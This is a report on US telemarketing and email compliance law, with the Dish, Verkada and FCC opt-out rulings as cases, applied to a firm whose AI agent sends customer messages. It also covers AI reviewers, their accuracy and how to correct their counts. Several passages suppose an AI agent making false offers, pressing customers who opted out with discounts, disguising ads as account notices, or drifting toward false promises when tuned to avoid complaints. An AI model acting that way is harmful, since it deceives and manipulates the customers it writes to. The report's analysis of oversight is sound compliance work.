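Such a plan mainly protects the supplier from having good deliveries rejected. A delivery with 2% defects, or 1,000 bad items, would still pass more than half the time. That may be reasonable for screws, where both sides have agreed on a price that allows for some bad ones, but the heating firm's customers have made no such agreement.

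Factories offer a more useful lesson in how to handle a failed batch. The buyer can return the delivery or have every item in it inspected. Similarly, a firm that reads a sample of its AI agent's emails before sending any can discard the batch or check every email, but a firm that reads the sample after sending them can only apologise.

### Matching every call in the Dish cases

Some violations can be counted without sampling. In the government's case against Dish, the company produced records of about 435 million calls from September 2007 to March 2010. Notes in the records showed which calls belonged to sales campaigns, and Erez Yoeli, the government's expert, compared the numbers called in those campaigns with the do-not-call registry. According to Myerscough, Yoeli found about 2.2 million calls to registered numbers for which Dish did not claim that the person was an existing customer,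 and another 1.1 million for which that claim was invalid.

Dish's expert, John Taylor, analysed the same records and argued that 88% of the 2.2 million calls should not count, for instance because the phone never rang or the call went to a business. Neither figure has any sampling error. The experts disagreed about which calls were violations, and more data of the same kind would not have settled that. The court withdrew part of this December 2014 ruling in 2015, as Myerscough noted in her 2017 findings, so the counts are better evidence of how the experts worked than of what Dish was finally liable for.

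Yoeli did use a sample to find out what kinds of phone lines Dish had called, which the call records did not show. In the data for 2007 to 2010, 69% of the sampled sales calls went to numbers that a contractor identified as residential landlines. Leaving out the numbers that the contractor could not classify raised the share to 94%. Reviewers of an AI agent's messages will also find statements they cannot verify, and the firm should report these separately instead of counting them as clean.

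Dish's 2008 analysis of its older call records, which later counted against it in court, shows the danger of choosing what to examine by date. The analysis covered four months in 2005 and every April and October from 2004 to 2007. These months were not a random sample, and illegal calls tended to come in bursts. A contractor for Dish TV Now, one of Dish's retailers, placed more than 6.6 million recorded sales calls between May and August 2004. Those calls were not in Dish's own records, but anyone checking only April and October of that year would have missed them all.

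In the private lawsuit over calls by Satellite Systems Network, another Dish retailer, the plaintiffs' expert Anya Verkhovskaya started from 1.6 million calls in the records of the retailer's dialling service. Eagles (2017), in *Krakauer v. Dish Network L.L.C*, describes how she narrowed them down:

1. She removed incoming calls and calls that did not connect, which left about 230,000.
2. She removed numbers that the retailer had called only once, because the law requires more than one call. About 164,500 calls remained.
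3. She removed numbers that were not on the registry a month before the period began. That left 66,468 calls to 23,625 numbers.
4. She removed business and government numbers, using the call records and a commercial database.

The jury found violations in just over 51,000 calls. Dish called Verkhovskaya's testimony wildly speculative, but Eagles, the trial judge, upheld the verdict.

A sample could have produced a similar total with much less work, but it would not have shown whom Dish had to pay. The records identified the people called, so the trial judge could enter judgment for about 11,000 of them without requiring a claim form, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Krakauer v. Dish Network, L.L.C* (Wilkinson, 2019). The final judgment covered 18,066 people.

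This analysis worked because whether a call was unlawful depended mostly on the number, the date and a few facts about the recipient, so nobody had to know what the salesperson said. If the lawsuit had been about false prices, the experts would have needed recordings and someone to listen to them.

### Screening every message with an AI reviewer

A full check is an automated test that a firm runs on every message. Ordinary software is enough to check messages against a suppression list. To check for false promises, a firm can use an AI reviewer, a language model that is given the message and the firm's rules and reports whether the message breaks any rule.

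Suppose 50 of the heating firm's 50,000 messages are faulty, and its AI reviewer catches 90% of faulty messages and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The reviewer would flag 45 faulty messages and about 500 clean ones, and miss 5 faulty ones. Only about 8% of the flagged messages would be faulty.

Reading all 545 flagged messages would take about 20 hours, only slightly more than the firm spends on its random sample, and staff would find up to 45 faulty messages. In 500 messages picked at random, they would find one every other month on average. However, staff who open eleven false alarms for each real fault may stop reading carefully.

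The rate of false flags matters so much because faulty messages are rare. *Towards Automated Quality Assurance of Patent Specifications* (2025) tested an AI check of formal drafting rules on 10,841 sentences from patents, of which 5% broke a rule. The check missed none of these and wrongly flagged only 0.51% of the others, so 91% of its flags were correct. Only 0.1% of the heating firm's messages are faulty, so a check with the same accuracy would produce 50 correct flags and about 255 false ones, which means only 16% of its flags would be correct.

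### Correcting the AI reviewer's count

In the example, the AI reviewer flags 1.09% of messages, almost eleven times the true fault rate of 0.1%, so the firm cannot report the flagged share as its fault rate without correcting it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that such raw figures are generally biased, and corrects them using a set of items that both people and the AI reviewer have judged.

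The usual correction comes from medical screening. If r is the share of faulty messages that the AI reviewer catches and f is the share of clean messages that it wrongly flags, then

flagged share = r × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for the fault rate gives

p = (flagged share − f) / (r − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives an equivalent formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. For the heating firm, (1.09% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) comes to 0.1%, the correct answer.

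However, when faults are rare, a small error in f changes the estimate a lot. If the firm believed that its AI reviewer wrongly flagged 0.9% of clean messages instead of 1%, it would estimate 106 faulty messages instead of 50. At 1.1%, the estimate would be negative. To measure f to within a tenth of a percentage point, staff would have to read about 38,000 clean messages. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the margin of error can also increase sharply with a weak AI reviewer, because the formula divides by a small number when r is not much larger than f.

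A simpler method is to read some flagged and some unflagged messages. Suppose staff read 218 of the 545 flagged messages and 282 of the 49,455 unflagged ones. They find 18 faulty messages in the flagged sample, so they estimate 45 among all 545. They find none in the unflagged sample, so their best estimate for the whole month is also 45.

The estimate is still least certain for the unflagged messages. Staff found no faults in the 282 they read, but by the rule of three, the AI reviewer could have missed up to about 520 faults. If staff had happened to read one of the five it really missed, that message would have counted as 175, raising the estimate from 45 to 220. The sample works well for removing false flags from the count. It can also reveal that an AI reviewer misses faults on a large scale, but it cannot show that the misses are few.

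The firm can better estimate how many faulty messages its AI reviewer misses by testing it on messages with known faults. If the reviewer catches 90 of 100 test messages, the firm can divide the 45 real faulty messages in the flagged pile by 0.9 to estimate a total of 50. With 100 test messages, the range around that estimate would be only about 48 to 54, leaving aside the uncertainty in the 45. But the firm will overestimate the share the reviewer catches if staff write test messages with obvious faults and the AI agent produces subtle ones.

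People also make mistakes when they judge messages. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that anyone who treats human labels as the truth is measuring how well the AI reviewer agrees with the human, not how often it is right. The firm should therefore have a second person read some of the same messages, especially those where the first person and the AI reviewer disagreed.

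### How accurate AI reviewers are

*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 318 simulated customer service conversations with airlines, healthcare providers and insurers. The researchers based the rules for the AI agent on real companies' guidelines. In each conversation, the agent followed a version with about 30% of the steps altered, so the researchers knew exactly which replies broke the original rules. The reviewers received the original rules and had to identify, for every reply, which rule applied and whether the reply broke it.

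Gemini 3 Pro did best, catching 91% to 95% of violations, depending on the industry. GPT-5 caught 78% to 84%, and the older GPT-4o only 51% to 57%. Judging a whole conversation correctly was much harder. Gemini 3 Pro did so for about half of the conversations and GPT-5 for 28% to 47%. Length explains much of the difference, since an AI reviewer that judges 96% of replies correctly will judge all 17 replies in a conversation correctly only half the time.

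The researchers made the test hard by keeping an altered rule only if another AI reviewer had missed the violation it caused, so everyday faults are probably easier to catch. Newer models may also do better. But more than a fifth of the replies in the test were violations, so it shows little about how well an AI reviewer performs when only one message in a thousand is faulty. The published scores also don't give a simple rate of false flags, because they count a correctly passed reply as an error if the AI reviewer names the wrong rule.

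GPT-5 was too strict with some acceptable replies, such as by requiring exact wording where the rules allowed a paraphrase, and too lenient with some violations, such as when the AI agent continued a conversation it should have transferred to a person. For the heating firm, a failure to transfer would be among the worst faults to miss.

Yang and colleagues trained a much smaller model for this task, and it beat GPT-5 at catching violations in all three industries. But the researchers tested it on conversations produced in the same way as its training data. Some of the researchers also worked at Cresta, which sells AI software to call centres. A firm should test such a model on its own messages before relying on this result.

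Other recent tests were less encouraging. In *PROBE* (2026), two of the researchers judged 208 cases in which an AI agent might have broken a policy that needed interpretation. They agreed on 207 and found violations in 20% of those, while the AI reviewer flagged 77%. It missed 4 violations and raised 121 false alarms. By these figures, it caught about 90% of violations, as in the heating firm's example, but wrongly flagged 73% of acceptable cases, compared with 1% in that example. At the heating firm, that rate would produce more than 36,000 false flags a month.

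*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports the opposite problem. In one test, a panel of three recent models, Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, agreed with human reviewers on 24 of 30 AI agent runs. But the humans had found violations in five runs, and the panel caught only one of them. An AI reviewer that never flagged anything would have agreed with the humans on 25 runs. Five violations are too few to establish how often the panel misses them, but the result shows why a vendor's claim of "80% agreement with humans" means little on its own.

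Pinterest got better results with a majority vote of three AI reviewers, which was nearly as accurate overall as a single human reviewer in two policy areas. In one area, the share of violations it caught was 5 percentage points lower than the human's, but it also raised fewer false alarms. Individual models varied widely. In that same area, Claude Opus 4.6's share was 14 points lower than the human's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points higher. Pinterest therefore tests every model update against cases its experts have already decided.

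In these studies, the accuracy of AI reviewers depended on the model, the rules and how often faults occurred, so the firm has to measure its own AI reviewer on its own messages. It should also give the AI reviewer documents that the AI agent did not use. If both work from the same outdated price list, the AI reviewer will approve the outdated prices.

### Which duties suit software and which need a reader

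Software can check whether every message complies with a duty if compliance depends on a list, a clock or a fixed piece of text. If compliance depends on what the message means, software can at best help a reader decide what to look at.

| Duty | What software can check every time | What a reader still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression list | Whether the recipient is on it | Whether an unclear reply was a request to stop |
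| Calling hours | The recipient's local time | Very little, if the location is right |
| Sender's identity | Whether the firm's name and postal address appear | Whether the message misleads people about who is writing |
| Opt-out link | Whether the link is there and works | Whether people can easily find it |
| Truth | Whether prices and dates match the firm's records | Whether the message leaves out an important condition |
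| Promises | Words such as "free" or "guarantee" | Whether the firm actually makes this offer |
| Tone | Little beyond insults and banned words | Whether the message suits the customer's situation |

Even the simple checks need good data. The TSR allows sales calls only between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. in the recipient's location, and software that infers the time zone from the area code will sometimes be wrong because people keep their mobile numbers when they move. A check for an opt-out link should open the link, since one of Compu-Finder's links led to an error message. Sampling makes no sense for these duties because the lookup costs almost nothing, while a single unlawful call that sampling misses can cost $500 or more.

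Readers should spend their time on the duties that software cannot check. They also need to see the customer's record and know what the firm sells. A false promise of a free boiler repair looks like a good offer to a reader who doesn't know the firm's products, and a cheerful renewal email looks fine to one who doesn't know that the customer has just reported a death in the family.

Software becomes useful again once a reader has found a fault. If 40 of the month's emails promise the free repair, a random sample of 500 messages has about a one in three chance of including at least one. If a reader recognises the promise as false, software can search all 40,000 emails for similar ones, and the firm can then write to every customer who received one.

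## Consent, opt-outs and complaints

The heating firm's staff read 500 of the 50,000 messages that its AI agent sends each month. Customers read many of the others, and their consent, opt-outs and complaints are the firm's other main source of information about messages its staff never see.

Consent is permission that a person gives in advance for a firm to contact them for a certain purpose. It doesn't show whether the messages will be accurate. An opt-out, which US regulators also call revocation of consent, is a request to receive no more messages. Customers rarely give a reason for opting out; they may have moved house or caught the AI agent in a lie. A complaint is a report to the firm, a mail provider or a regulator that a message was unwanted or wrong. Complaints are the most direct sign of a fault, but they often go to someone other than the firm.

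### How quickly a sender must stop

CAN-SPAM gives a sender 10 business days to honour an opt-out, and the opt-out link or address must keep working for at least 30 days after the email goes out. The sender may not charge a fee, ask for anything beyond the email address and the person's preferences, or require more than a reply or a visit to a single web page. It may let people choose which categories of email to stop, but it must include an option to stop all its commercial email. Canada's law also allows 10 business days but requires the unsubscribe mechanism to work for 60 days.

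Under the TCPA, a caller must honour an opt-out within a reasonable time, and at most 10 business days. The FCC had considered a 24-hour limit, according to the law firm Mintz (2023). It settled on the longer limit in 2024, but reserved the right to change it as technology improved.

Allowing ten business days to honor an opt-out makes sense for a company that passes lists between departments and contractors. But an AI agent that writes to each customer twice a week could send four more messages in those two weeks. If the agent and the suppression list share a database, the firm can stop the messages within seconds and has little reason to take longer.

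### The FCC's rules on how to opt out

The FCC decided in 2015 that people could withdraw consent to robocalls in any reasonable way that clearly expressed their wish, and that callers could not insist on a method of their own. In 2024 the agency turned this into a detailed rule, which named three methods that always counted as reasonable: an automated voice or key-press option during a call, a reply to a text with one of seven words such as "stop" or "unsubscribe", and a website or phone number that the caller provided for opt-outs. Other wording also counted if a reasonable person would understand it as an opt-out.

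A second part of the 2024 rule, known as "revoke all", would have applied an opt-out sent in reply to one type of robocall to every robocall from that caller that needed consent. A customer who replied "stop" to a bank's payment reminders would also have stopped getting the bank's security codes.

The FCC first postponed this part from April 2025 to April 2026. Kelley Drye's *Important “Robocall” Regulatory Updates* (2026) reports a second delay, in January 2026, to 31 January 2027. The seven opt-out words and the deadline of 10 business days stayed in force throughout.

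In September 2026 the FCC published a draft order that replaced the "revoke all" rule and dropped the principle that consumers may revoke consent by any reasonable method. The commissioners adopted the order 3–0 on 30 September, according to *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect* (Gayed, 2026). The final wording, quoted in the law firm Wiley's November alert *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, keeps both of these main changes, which took effect on 25 November.

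A caller may now name one or more of the three methods as the only way to opt out, and ignore requests made any other way. It must clearly disclose the method in the call or text. A caller that names no method must still honour any reasonable request.

The caller may also treat an opt-out from an informational robocall as covering only that category of call, but an opt-out from a marketing robocall ends all marketing robocalls from that caller. If a customer opts out of the heating firm's automated appointment reminders, the firm's AI agent may still phone her about a safety recall. If she opts out of a renewal offer, the agent must not phone her with a different offer.

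### The banks' costs and the consumer groups' conditions

The American Bankers Association (2026) and seven other financial trade groups argued for change in January. Some banks told the association they had to build a system for every texting campaign to recognise replies that did not use the standard words. Others had employees read all such replies. The groups added that plaintiffs' lawyers might coach customers to opt out in "creative" ways that a bank would miss, and then sue. One bank already read every non-standard reply to its debt collection texts for this reason.

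They also objected to the cost of "revoke all". A bank's deposit and mortgage units often have separate calling systems, which the bank would have had to connect so that an opt-out from one reached the other. The groups doubted that customers wanted this, and cited a poll of 4,403 adults in which 62% worried that the rule would make their bank stop sending all messages, including fraud alerts. The association commissioned the poll, and mentioning the loss of fraud alerts in the question makes that answer more likely. The poll shows that people value the alerts, but it doesn't show what they mean when they reply "stop".

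The National Consumer Law Center (2026), writing with two other consumer groups, accepted both changes on conditions. Callers could require a single opt-out method if it was easy and automated and the message clearly described it. They could limit an opt-out to one type of message if the message disclosed that limit and offered an automated way to stop all messages. The groups thought a simple method that always works might serve people better than a right to opt out in any wording.

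By summer the two sides had a joint position. Dodd Frank Update's *Trades recommend FCC revise ‘revocation rule’* (2026) describes a letter in which the bankers, the debt collectors' association and the consumer law centre proposed these conditions and a deadline of seven business days, unless the caller could justify taking longer.

The FCC adopted the disclosure condition but left the seven-day deadline and the option to stop everything for a further round of comments, which runs until 28 December 2026. For now, someone who wants no informational robocalls may have to opt out of each category separately. The FCC called this burden minimal in its draft, which is reasonable for a company with two or three categories. But the draft did not define how broad a category can be, and a company could divide its messages into a dozen. A firm that uses an AI agent should set its categories in advance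 and label every message before it goes out. If the agent chooses the category after someone objects, it can put almost any later message in a new category.

### Opt-outs in a customer's own words

Language models weaken the banks' cost argument. If 1,000 customers a month reply in their own words and an employee spends a minute on each, reading the replies takes about 17 hours. An AI agent already reads every reply in order to answer it, so recognising "please leave me alone" as an opt-out costs almost nothing extra.

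The argument about lawsuits is harder to dismiss, because some replies have no clearly correct reading. "Not now, I'm at a funeral" is probably a request to wait. "You people again?" may be an opt-out or just annoyance. Even when requests are clear, an AI agent that correctly handles all 200 test replies asking the firm to stop could still miss up to 1.5% of such requests, by the rule of three (95% confidence). At that rate, if 300 customers a month opt out in their own words, four or five of them would keep getting messages.

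The firm can reduce this risk by letting ordinary software act on the seven standard opt-out words before the AI agent sees the reply. The agent can then add people to the suppression list, but it should have no way to remove them. For marketing, it should treat a doubtful reply as an opt-out, because missing an opt-out can cost the firm $500 or more, while a mistaken one loses it one possible sale. If a reply to an appointment reminder is doubtful, the agent should ask one short question, because a customer who wrongly stops getting reminders may miss a visit.

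An AI agent may also correctly identify an opt-out request but still try to change the person's mind. Companies often instruct support staff to win back departing customers, and an agent with a similar instruction may respond to an opt-out by offering a discount. On sales calls, the TSR forbids a company to interfere with a person's right to get on its do-not-call list, for example by harassing them, hanging up or requiring them to listen to a sales pitch first. Under the FCC's rules, a company may send one text to confirm an opt-out, but that text may not contain any marketing, such as an offer of 20% off for staying subscribed.

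The FCC also requires prerecorded or artificial-voice sales calls to offer an automated way to opt out by voice or key press. The mechanism must add the number to the company's do-not-call list and end the call immediately. An AI agent that does both as soon as it hears "take me off your list" arguably satisfies this rule without a keypad menu, but one that asks for a reason first does not.

The new freedom to insist on one opt-out method is therefore of little use for sales calls. The FCC's change does not alter the TSR, whose examples of interference also include making a person call a different number to opt out. For informational calls, the heating firm could lawfully name a website as the only way to opt out and let its AI agent keep phoning a customer who has told the agent to stop. The firm would then have a recording of the customer's request and of its own software acknowledging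 it. Insisting on one method made sense when reading free text was expensive, but a firm whose AI agent understands the request should honour it anyway.

### One suppression list for several AI agents

Suppose the heating firm uses three AI agents, for renewal emails, phone calls and customer support. If each keeps its own notes, a customer who tells the support agent to stop the sales calls may still get one the next day. The law treats all three agents as one company, and Dish was held responsible when it failed to share do-not-call requests among its retailers.

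| What the customer does | What must stop | How the firm may get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unsubscribes from a sales email | All the firm's commercial email, unless she chose only some categories | The support agent later emails her an offer |
| Says "don't call again" on a sales call | All the firm's sales calls | The phone agent gets a new list of prospects that includes her |
| Opts out of automated reminder calls | At least that category of call | A new booking switches the reminders back on |

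Banks have had trouble for years making an opt-out sent to one business unit bind all the others. The FCC referred to this difficulty in January, when it extended the delay of its "revoke all" rule. A small firm that is just starting to use AI agents has no old systems to connect, so it can easily avoid the problem by giving every agent the same opt-out list from the start.

The sending tool should check that list as each message goes out. If an AI agent drafts 250 emails on Monday and the firm sends them on Wednesday after reading a sample, a check on Monday would miss everyone who opted out on Tuesday. Each entry should record the phone number or email address, the category, the time and the customer's exact words. If a customer writes "stop contacting me", the firm should block calls and texts too, because she did not limit her request to email.

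The joint letter from the banks and consumer groups proposes that a division count as a separate caller if it obtained its own consent and consistently presented itself as separate. That may suit a bank whose mortgage customers do not think of it as their credit card company. But if the FCC adopts this, some firms may be tempted to give each AI agent its own name and brand so that an opt-out from one does not apply to the others. The FCC should rule that out, because giving an agent its own name does not make it a separate line of business.

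### Political calls without consent

Political campaigns have more freedom to call people than companies do. The national do-not-call registry does not cover their calls, and they can make up to three recorded calls in 30 days to a home landline without consent. But they need consent, like any other caller, to make a recorded or artificial-voice call to a mobile phone.

The petition from the conservative group Club for Growth would remove that requirement. The FCC put the petition out for comment in October 2026 and could have ruled as early as the end of that month, according to Associated Press' *FCC Considers Allows Political Robocalls Before Midterms, Including AI-Created* (2026). There is no sign that the FCC ruled before the midterm elections on 3 November or since.

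The best argument for the change is free speech. Political speech has the strongest constitutional protection, and the consent rule keeps campaigns from using recorded calls to reach the many voters who no longer have a landline. Political consultants took a similar argument to the Supreme Court in Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants (2020). The Court struck down an exception for calls that collect government-backed debts but left the consent rule in place, including for campaigns.

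*Robocall proposal could open floodgates before Election Day* (Viviani, 2026) reports that consumer advocates fear a surge of unwanted calls. The consent rule has also helped the FCC punish deception. In 2023 it fined Jacob Wohl, Jack Burkman and Burkman's firm $5.1 million, or $4,500 per call, for 1,141 recorded calls to mobile phones. The calls falsely warned voters that voting by mail would let the police and debt collectors track them. The FCC did not have to prove that the message was false, because the callers had no consent. If campaigns no longer needed consent, the agency would lose this simple way to act against such calls.

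Without the consent rule, voters would have to rely on opting out, which works only after each caller's first call. If 20 campaigns and committees each had an AI agent phone a voter once, she would get 20 calls that opting out could not prevent. The free speech argument does not seem strong enough to justify that burden, since campaigns can still have volunteers dial by hand.

### Failed opt-outs at Experian and Verkada

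In August 2023 the credit reporting company Experian agreed to pay $650,000 to settle FTC allegations that it had violated CAN-SPAM. The FTC alleged that Experian sent promotional emails with no way to unsubscribe to people who had opened a free account, for example to freeze their credit report. Some of the emails were presented as important information about the person's account, although they advertised Experian's products.

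In August 2024, Verkada, which sells security cameras to businesses, agreed to pay $2.95 million, then the largest penalty the FTC had obtained under CAN-SPAM. The FTC alleged that the company had sent prospective customers more than 30 million commercial emails in three years, that some lacked an unsubscribe link or postal address, and that the company had failed to honour opt-outs. The case also covered poor security that had let a hacker view customers' cameras, but the penalty was for the emails.

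The Verkada penalty comes to about ten cents per email the company sent, although not every email broke the law. At that rate, a penalty alone would hardly discourage a firm that profits from its emails.

An AI agent could repeat Experian's mistake without anyone intending it. If the heating firm tells its agent to get more customers to open its emails, the agent may well give an offer the subject line "Important information about your account". The firm's sending tool should add an unsubscribe link to every email except those that a fixed rule marks as purely about an existing transaction, so that the agent's wording cannot remove the customer's ability to opt out.

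### Complaint limits at Gmail, Yahoo and Microsoft

Mail providers often act faster than regulators. Since February 2024, Google has required senders to keep the share of their emails that Gmail users report as spam below 0.3%, and it tells bulk senders to stay below 0.1%. Google permanently classifies a sender as a bulk sender once it has sent about 5,000 or more emails to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours.

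Google calculates the rate daily by dividing the number of emails users mark as spam by the number that reach active users' inboxes. Suppose 16,000 of the heating firm's 40,000 monthly emails go to active Gmail users' inboxes. The firm reaches 0.1% with 16 spam reports a month and 0.3% with 48. But it sends these users only about 530 emails on an average day, so two reports in one day produce a rate of 0.38%. A small sender should therefore watch the rate over several weeks and respond to a single bad day by checking that day's emails.

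Gmail may send more of a sender's emails to the spam folder or reject them if the sender exceeds the limit. A bulk sender above 0.3% also can't get Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below that level for seven days in a row. Since November 2025, Gmail has rejected more of the emails that break its requirements. Gmail can do all this without an investigation or a lawsuit. These measures can also affect the firm's other emails from the same domain, so unwanted renewal offers may keep appointment confirmations from reaching customers.

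Yahoo also sets a complaint limit of 0.3% and, like Google, counts only emails that reach the inbox. Since May 2025, Microsoft has required senders of more than 5,000 emails a day to its consumer addresses to authenticate them. It recommends a working unsubscribe link but has not published a similar complaint limit.

Google and Yahoo also require one-click unsubscribe for bulk marketing email. The sender puts a web address in the email's header, and the recipient's mail program shows an unsubscribe button. When the recipient presses it, the program sends a request to that address, so the recipient does not have to visit a page or log in. Senders must act on the request within two days, far sooner than CAN-SPAM requires. Because the request goes to a server and not to the reply address, an AI agent that only reads replies will not see it. The server has to update the shared suppression list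 itself.

### What complaints miss

A low complaint rate can hide serious problems. If Gmail sends half of a firm's emails to the spam folder because the firm has a poor reputation, few people see those emails and nobody needs to report them, so the firm's complaint rate may look excellent. Emails to addresses that do not exist produce no complaints either. In the AI Village, the agents had made up most of the addresses, so the number of returned emails would have been a much better warning than the number of complaints.

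People also often tolerate many unwanted messages before they complain. Thomas Krakauer complained to Dish about calls to his own phone from one of its retailers, and a jury later found violations in more than 51,000 of that retailer's calls. If one affected customer in 50 complains, ten complaints mean about 500 affected customers. A firm usually does not know what share of affected customers complain, so it cannot judge the size of a problem from the number of complaints.

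The most important gap in complaint data is false messages that recipients welcome. If the heating firm's AI agent promises 40 customers a free boiler repair, they have no reason to report the message as spam, and some will renew because of the offer. The complaints will come months later, when a boiler breaks and the firm refuses to repair it for free. An honest but dull renewal notice, however, may draw dozens of spam reports. Adjusting the AI agent to minimise complaints could therefore lead it to make more false promises. The firm should use complaints to find unwanted messages and check for false ones separately.

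## Records, audits and who must answer for them

On 5 June 2017, Judge Myerscough ordered Dish to pay $280 million and issued an injunction setting out in unusual detail how the company must supervise calls it does not make itself. Dish had shown little interest in supervising such calls. According to the FTC, it received so many complaints about one retailer that its legal department had a standard reply, which the judge summed up as "go away, it's not our problem".

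### What the court ordered Dish to do

The U.S. District Court for the Central District of Illinois' *Order for Permanent Injunction* (2017) gave Dish 90 days to prove two things to the governments that had sued it: that Dish and its larger retailers were complying fully with the safe harbours for sales calls, and that none of them had placed prerecorded sales calls in the previous five years. Dish would be barred from making outbound sales calls for two years if it could not prove this about itself, and from accepting a retailer's orders for two years if it could not prove it about that retailer.

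Missing proof was enough for a ban here, although a regulator normally has to find violations. A firm in Dish's position could not defend itself by saying that it knows of no violations by its AI agent. Ninety days is long enough to collect existing records, but not to recreate ones that nobody kept.

Dish also had to hire an outside expert within 60 days to write a compliance plan, send it to the court and the governments, and carry it out in full. Twice a year for ten years, it had to hand over records of all its outbound calls and of the consents and customer relationships behind them, the complaints it had received, and its internal emails and chat messages about compliance. The messages would show whether managers had ignored warnings, though employees might also learn not to put warnings in writing.

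The governments could ask the judge, without telling Dish, to approve a surprise inspection of Dish or a larger retailer. They needed probable cause to suspect a violation, and had to notify Dish within 30 minutes of starting the inspection. They could also pose as customers without permission.

If Dish learned that one of its larger retailers was not meeting the safe harbour conditions, it had two days to send a written warning and had to terminate the retailer if it did not comply fully within 30 days. Retailers that made sales calls without Dish's written permission got no such grace period.

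Posing as a customer is the easiest of these methods to use on an AI agent. The heating firm could write to its own agent from ordinary-looking accounts and, for example, mention a smell of gas to see whether an employee takes over. It could also add a few of its own addresses to the contact list and mark them as opted out. If a sales email arrives at one of them, the suppression list has failed. Surprise inspections matter less, because an AI agent has no call centre to visit and an inspector would want its logs instead.

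### Career Education and Citizens Disability

Two later FTC orders deal with lead generators, businesses that collect possible customers' contact details and sell them to other companies. The buyer usually doesn't see what the lead generator told people in order to get their details.

Career Education ran for-profit colleges. The FTC alleged that some people expressed interest in its schools because they falsely believed that the military, an employer or an independent adviser recommended the schools, and that the company called some people up to six times a day. Career Education settled in August 2019 for $30 million, mainly for refunds, without admitting or denying the allegations. The law firm Goodwin (2019) notes that the company had used more than 70 lead generators, only three of which had faced FTC action. Checking the lead generators against a list of past offenders would therefore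 have cleared nearly all of them.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2019) requires Career Education, before it buys a person's details, to find out which websites and call centres that person dealt with. The company must review all the material those sources used and, if any of it is misleading, reject the lead and refuse to pay for it. It must also investigate complaints about lead generators promptly and completely.

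Citizens Disability helps people apply for Social Security disability benefits. The government alleged that it and a subsidiary made more than 25.7 million calls to numbers on the national registry, according to Sheppard Mullin's *FTC And DOJ Settle With Disability-Advocacy Company For Alleged Illegal Telemarketing Practices* (2025). The settlement set a $2 million penalty but suspended half once the companies paid $1 million. The $1 million comes to just under four cents per alleged call, so the duties in the order may matter more than the money.

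The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) bans the companies from making prerecorded sales calls at all. It also requires them to:

- approve or reject each lead generator's material in writing before the public sees it
- suspend a lead generator immediately, and withhold payment, if they know or should know that it has used misleading material
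- investigate every complaint about misleading material and write up the findings
- permanently terminate a lead generator that breaks the rules again after two suspensions in five years
- name an employee who is responsible for this system.

Career Education has to review material before it buys a lead, but the consumer may already have seen a false claim by then. Citizens Disability has to review material before anyone sees it, which protects people better but is hard to apply to an AI agent. The order covers "materially distinct" material, so the company need not review the same web page twice. An AI agent, however, may write 40,000 materially distinct emails a month. The heating firm can approve the standing instruction, the price list and its test results in advance, but it would still have to use sampling and software to check the emails.

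The Citizens Disability order requires the companies to keep a copy of each unique advertisement, with an exception for ads that some online platforms assemble automatically from text and images the advertiser supplies. For those ads, the companies may instead keep the components, the data on who saw the ads and the monitoring reports. This exception does not suit an AI agent, which writes new sentences rather than recombining supplied material. If the heating firm kept only its instruction and a monthly report, nobody could reconstruct a promise of a free boiler repair that the instruction never mentioned.

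### The record rules for sales calls

Companies that have never faced enforcement action can also be required to keep records. In 2024 the FTC rewrote the TSR's record rules for the first time since 1995. Companies previously had to keep their scripts, customer lists and consents for two years, but not a record of each call. The FTC (2024) explains that it often had to trace a call through several phone companies, and that some no longer had the records by the time the agency reached them.

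Current US federal regulations, as published online in the eCFR, require sellers and telemarketers to keep most records for five years. For each sales call, they must record who placed it, the seller and product it was for, both phone numbers, its time and length, the script, any recorded message and how the call ended. They must also keep every do-not-call request and record when they accessed the national registry and for which campaign. They must keep each script for five years after its last use.

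Records of consent must include a copy of the request as the person saw it, a copy of the answer, the date and the purpose. The FTC warns that an IP address with a time stamp is not enough, so a firm that buys leads should get the actual web form.

Each missing or inaccurate record is a violation. During the rulemaking, a small business federation objected that a firm could face ruinous penalties for recording calls in the wrong time zone, since the rule requires Coordinated Universal Time. If the heating firm made this mistake on 4,000 sales calls, the theoretical maximum penalty would be about $212 million.

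The FTC answered that its allowance for inadvertent gaps covers this case. As with the do-not-call safe harbour, the firm must have had procedures, training and monitoring in place. The gap must also have been temporary and inadvertent, and the firm must fix it within 30 days of discovering it. The allowance applies only to the records of individual calls, so a firm that loses its proof of consent gets no grace period.

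A seller and a telemarketer can agree in writing which of them keeps the records. If the telemarketer keeps them, the seller must check that it complies and retain access to the records. Without a clear agreement, both are responsible. If a vendor runs the heating firm's AI agent, the contract should therefore let the firm retrieve its records even after the contract ends.

The rule that a firm must record which script it used for each call fits AI agents badly, because an agent has no script in the ordinary sense. Its standing instruction comes closest, but two calls under the same instruction can contain different promises. Human callers present a milder version of this problem. A trade group told the FTC that well-trained telemarketers can depart from scripts or do without them, and the FTC relied on this when it decided that a script does not prove what a caller asked when seeking spoken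 consent. A firm that seeks consent this way must record both the question and the answer.

The FTC declined to require firms to record the whole call whenever someone gives spoken consent, because this would in effect have meant recording every sales call under the rule. So a firm could comply fully and still have no record of what its AI agent promised a customer. The recordkeeping rules also do not apply to most sales calls to businesses, and CAN-SPAM has no comparable rules for email.

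### A log for one message

The heating firm needs a fuller record than the TSR requires. Suppose its AI agent emails a customer about her renewal and wrongly promises a free boiler repair. A useful log entry for that email might look like this:

| What the log records | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Full text of renewal instruction, version 7 | Whether the firm asked for such an offer |
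| Person who authorised it | The service manager, on 2 November | Who can explain or change it |
| Model version | The exact version, and the date the vendor installed it | Which other emails may have the same fault |
| Recipient data | Her contract and the November price list | Whether the AI agent had the right facts |
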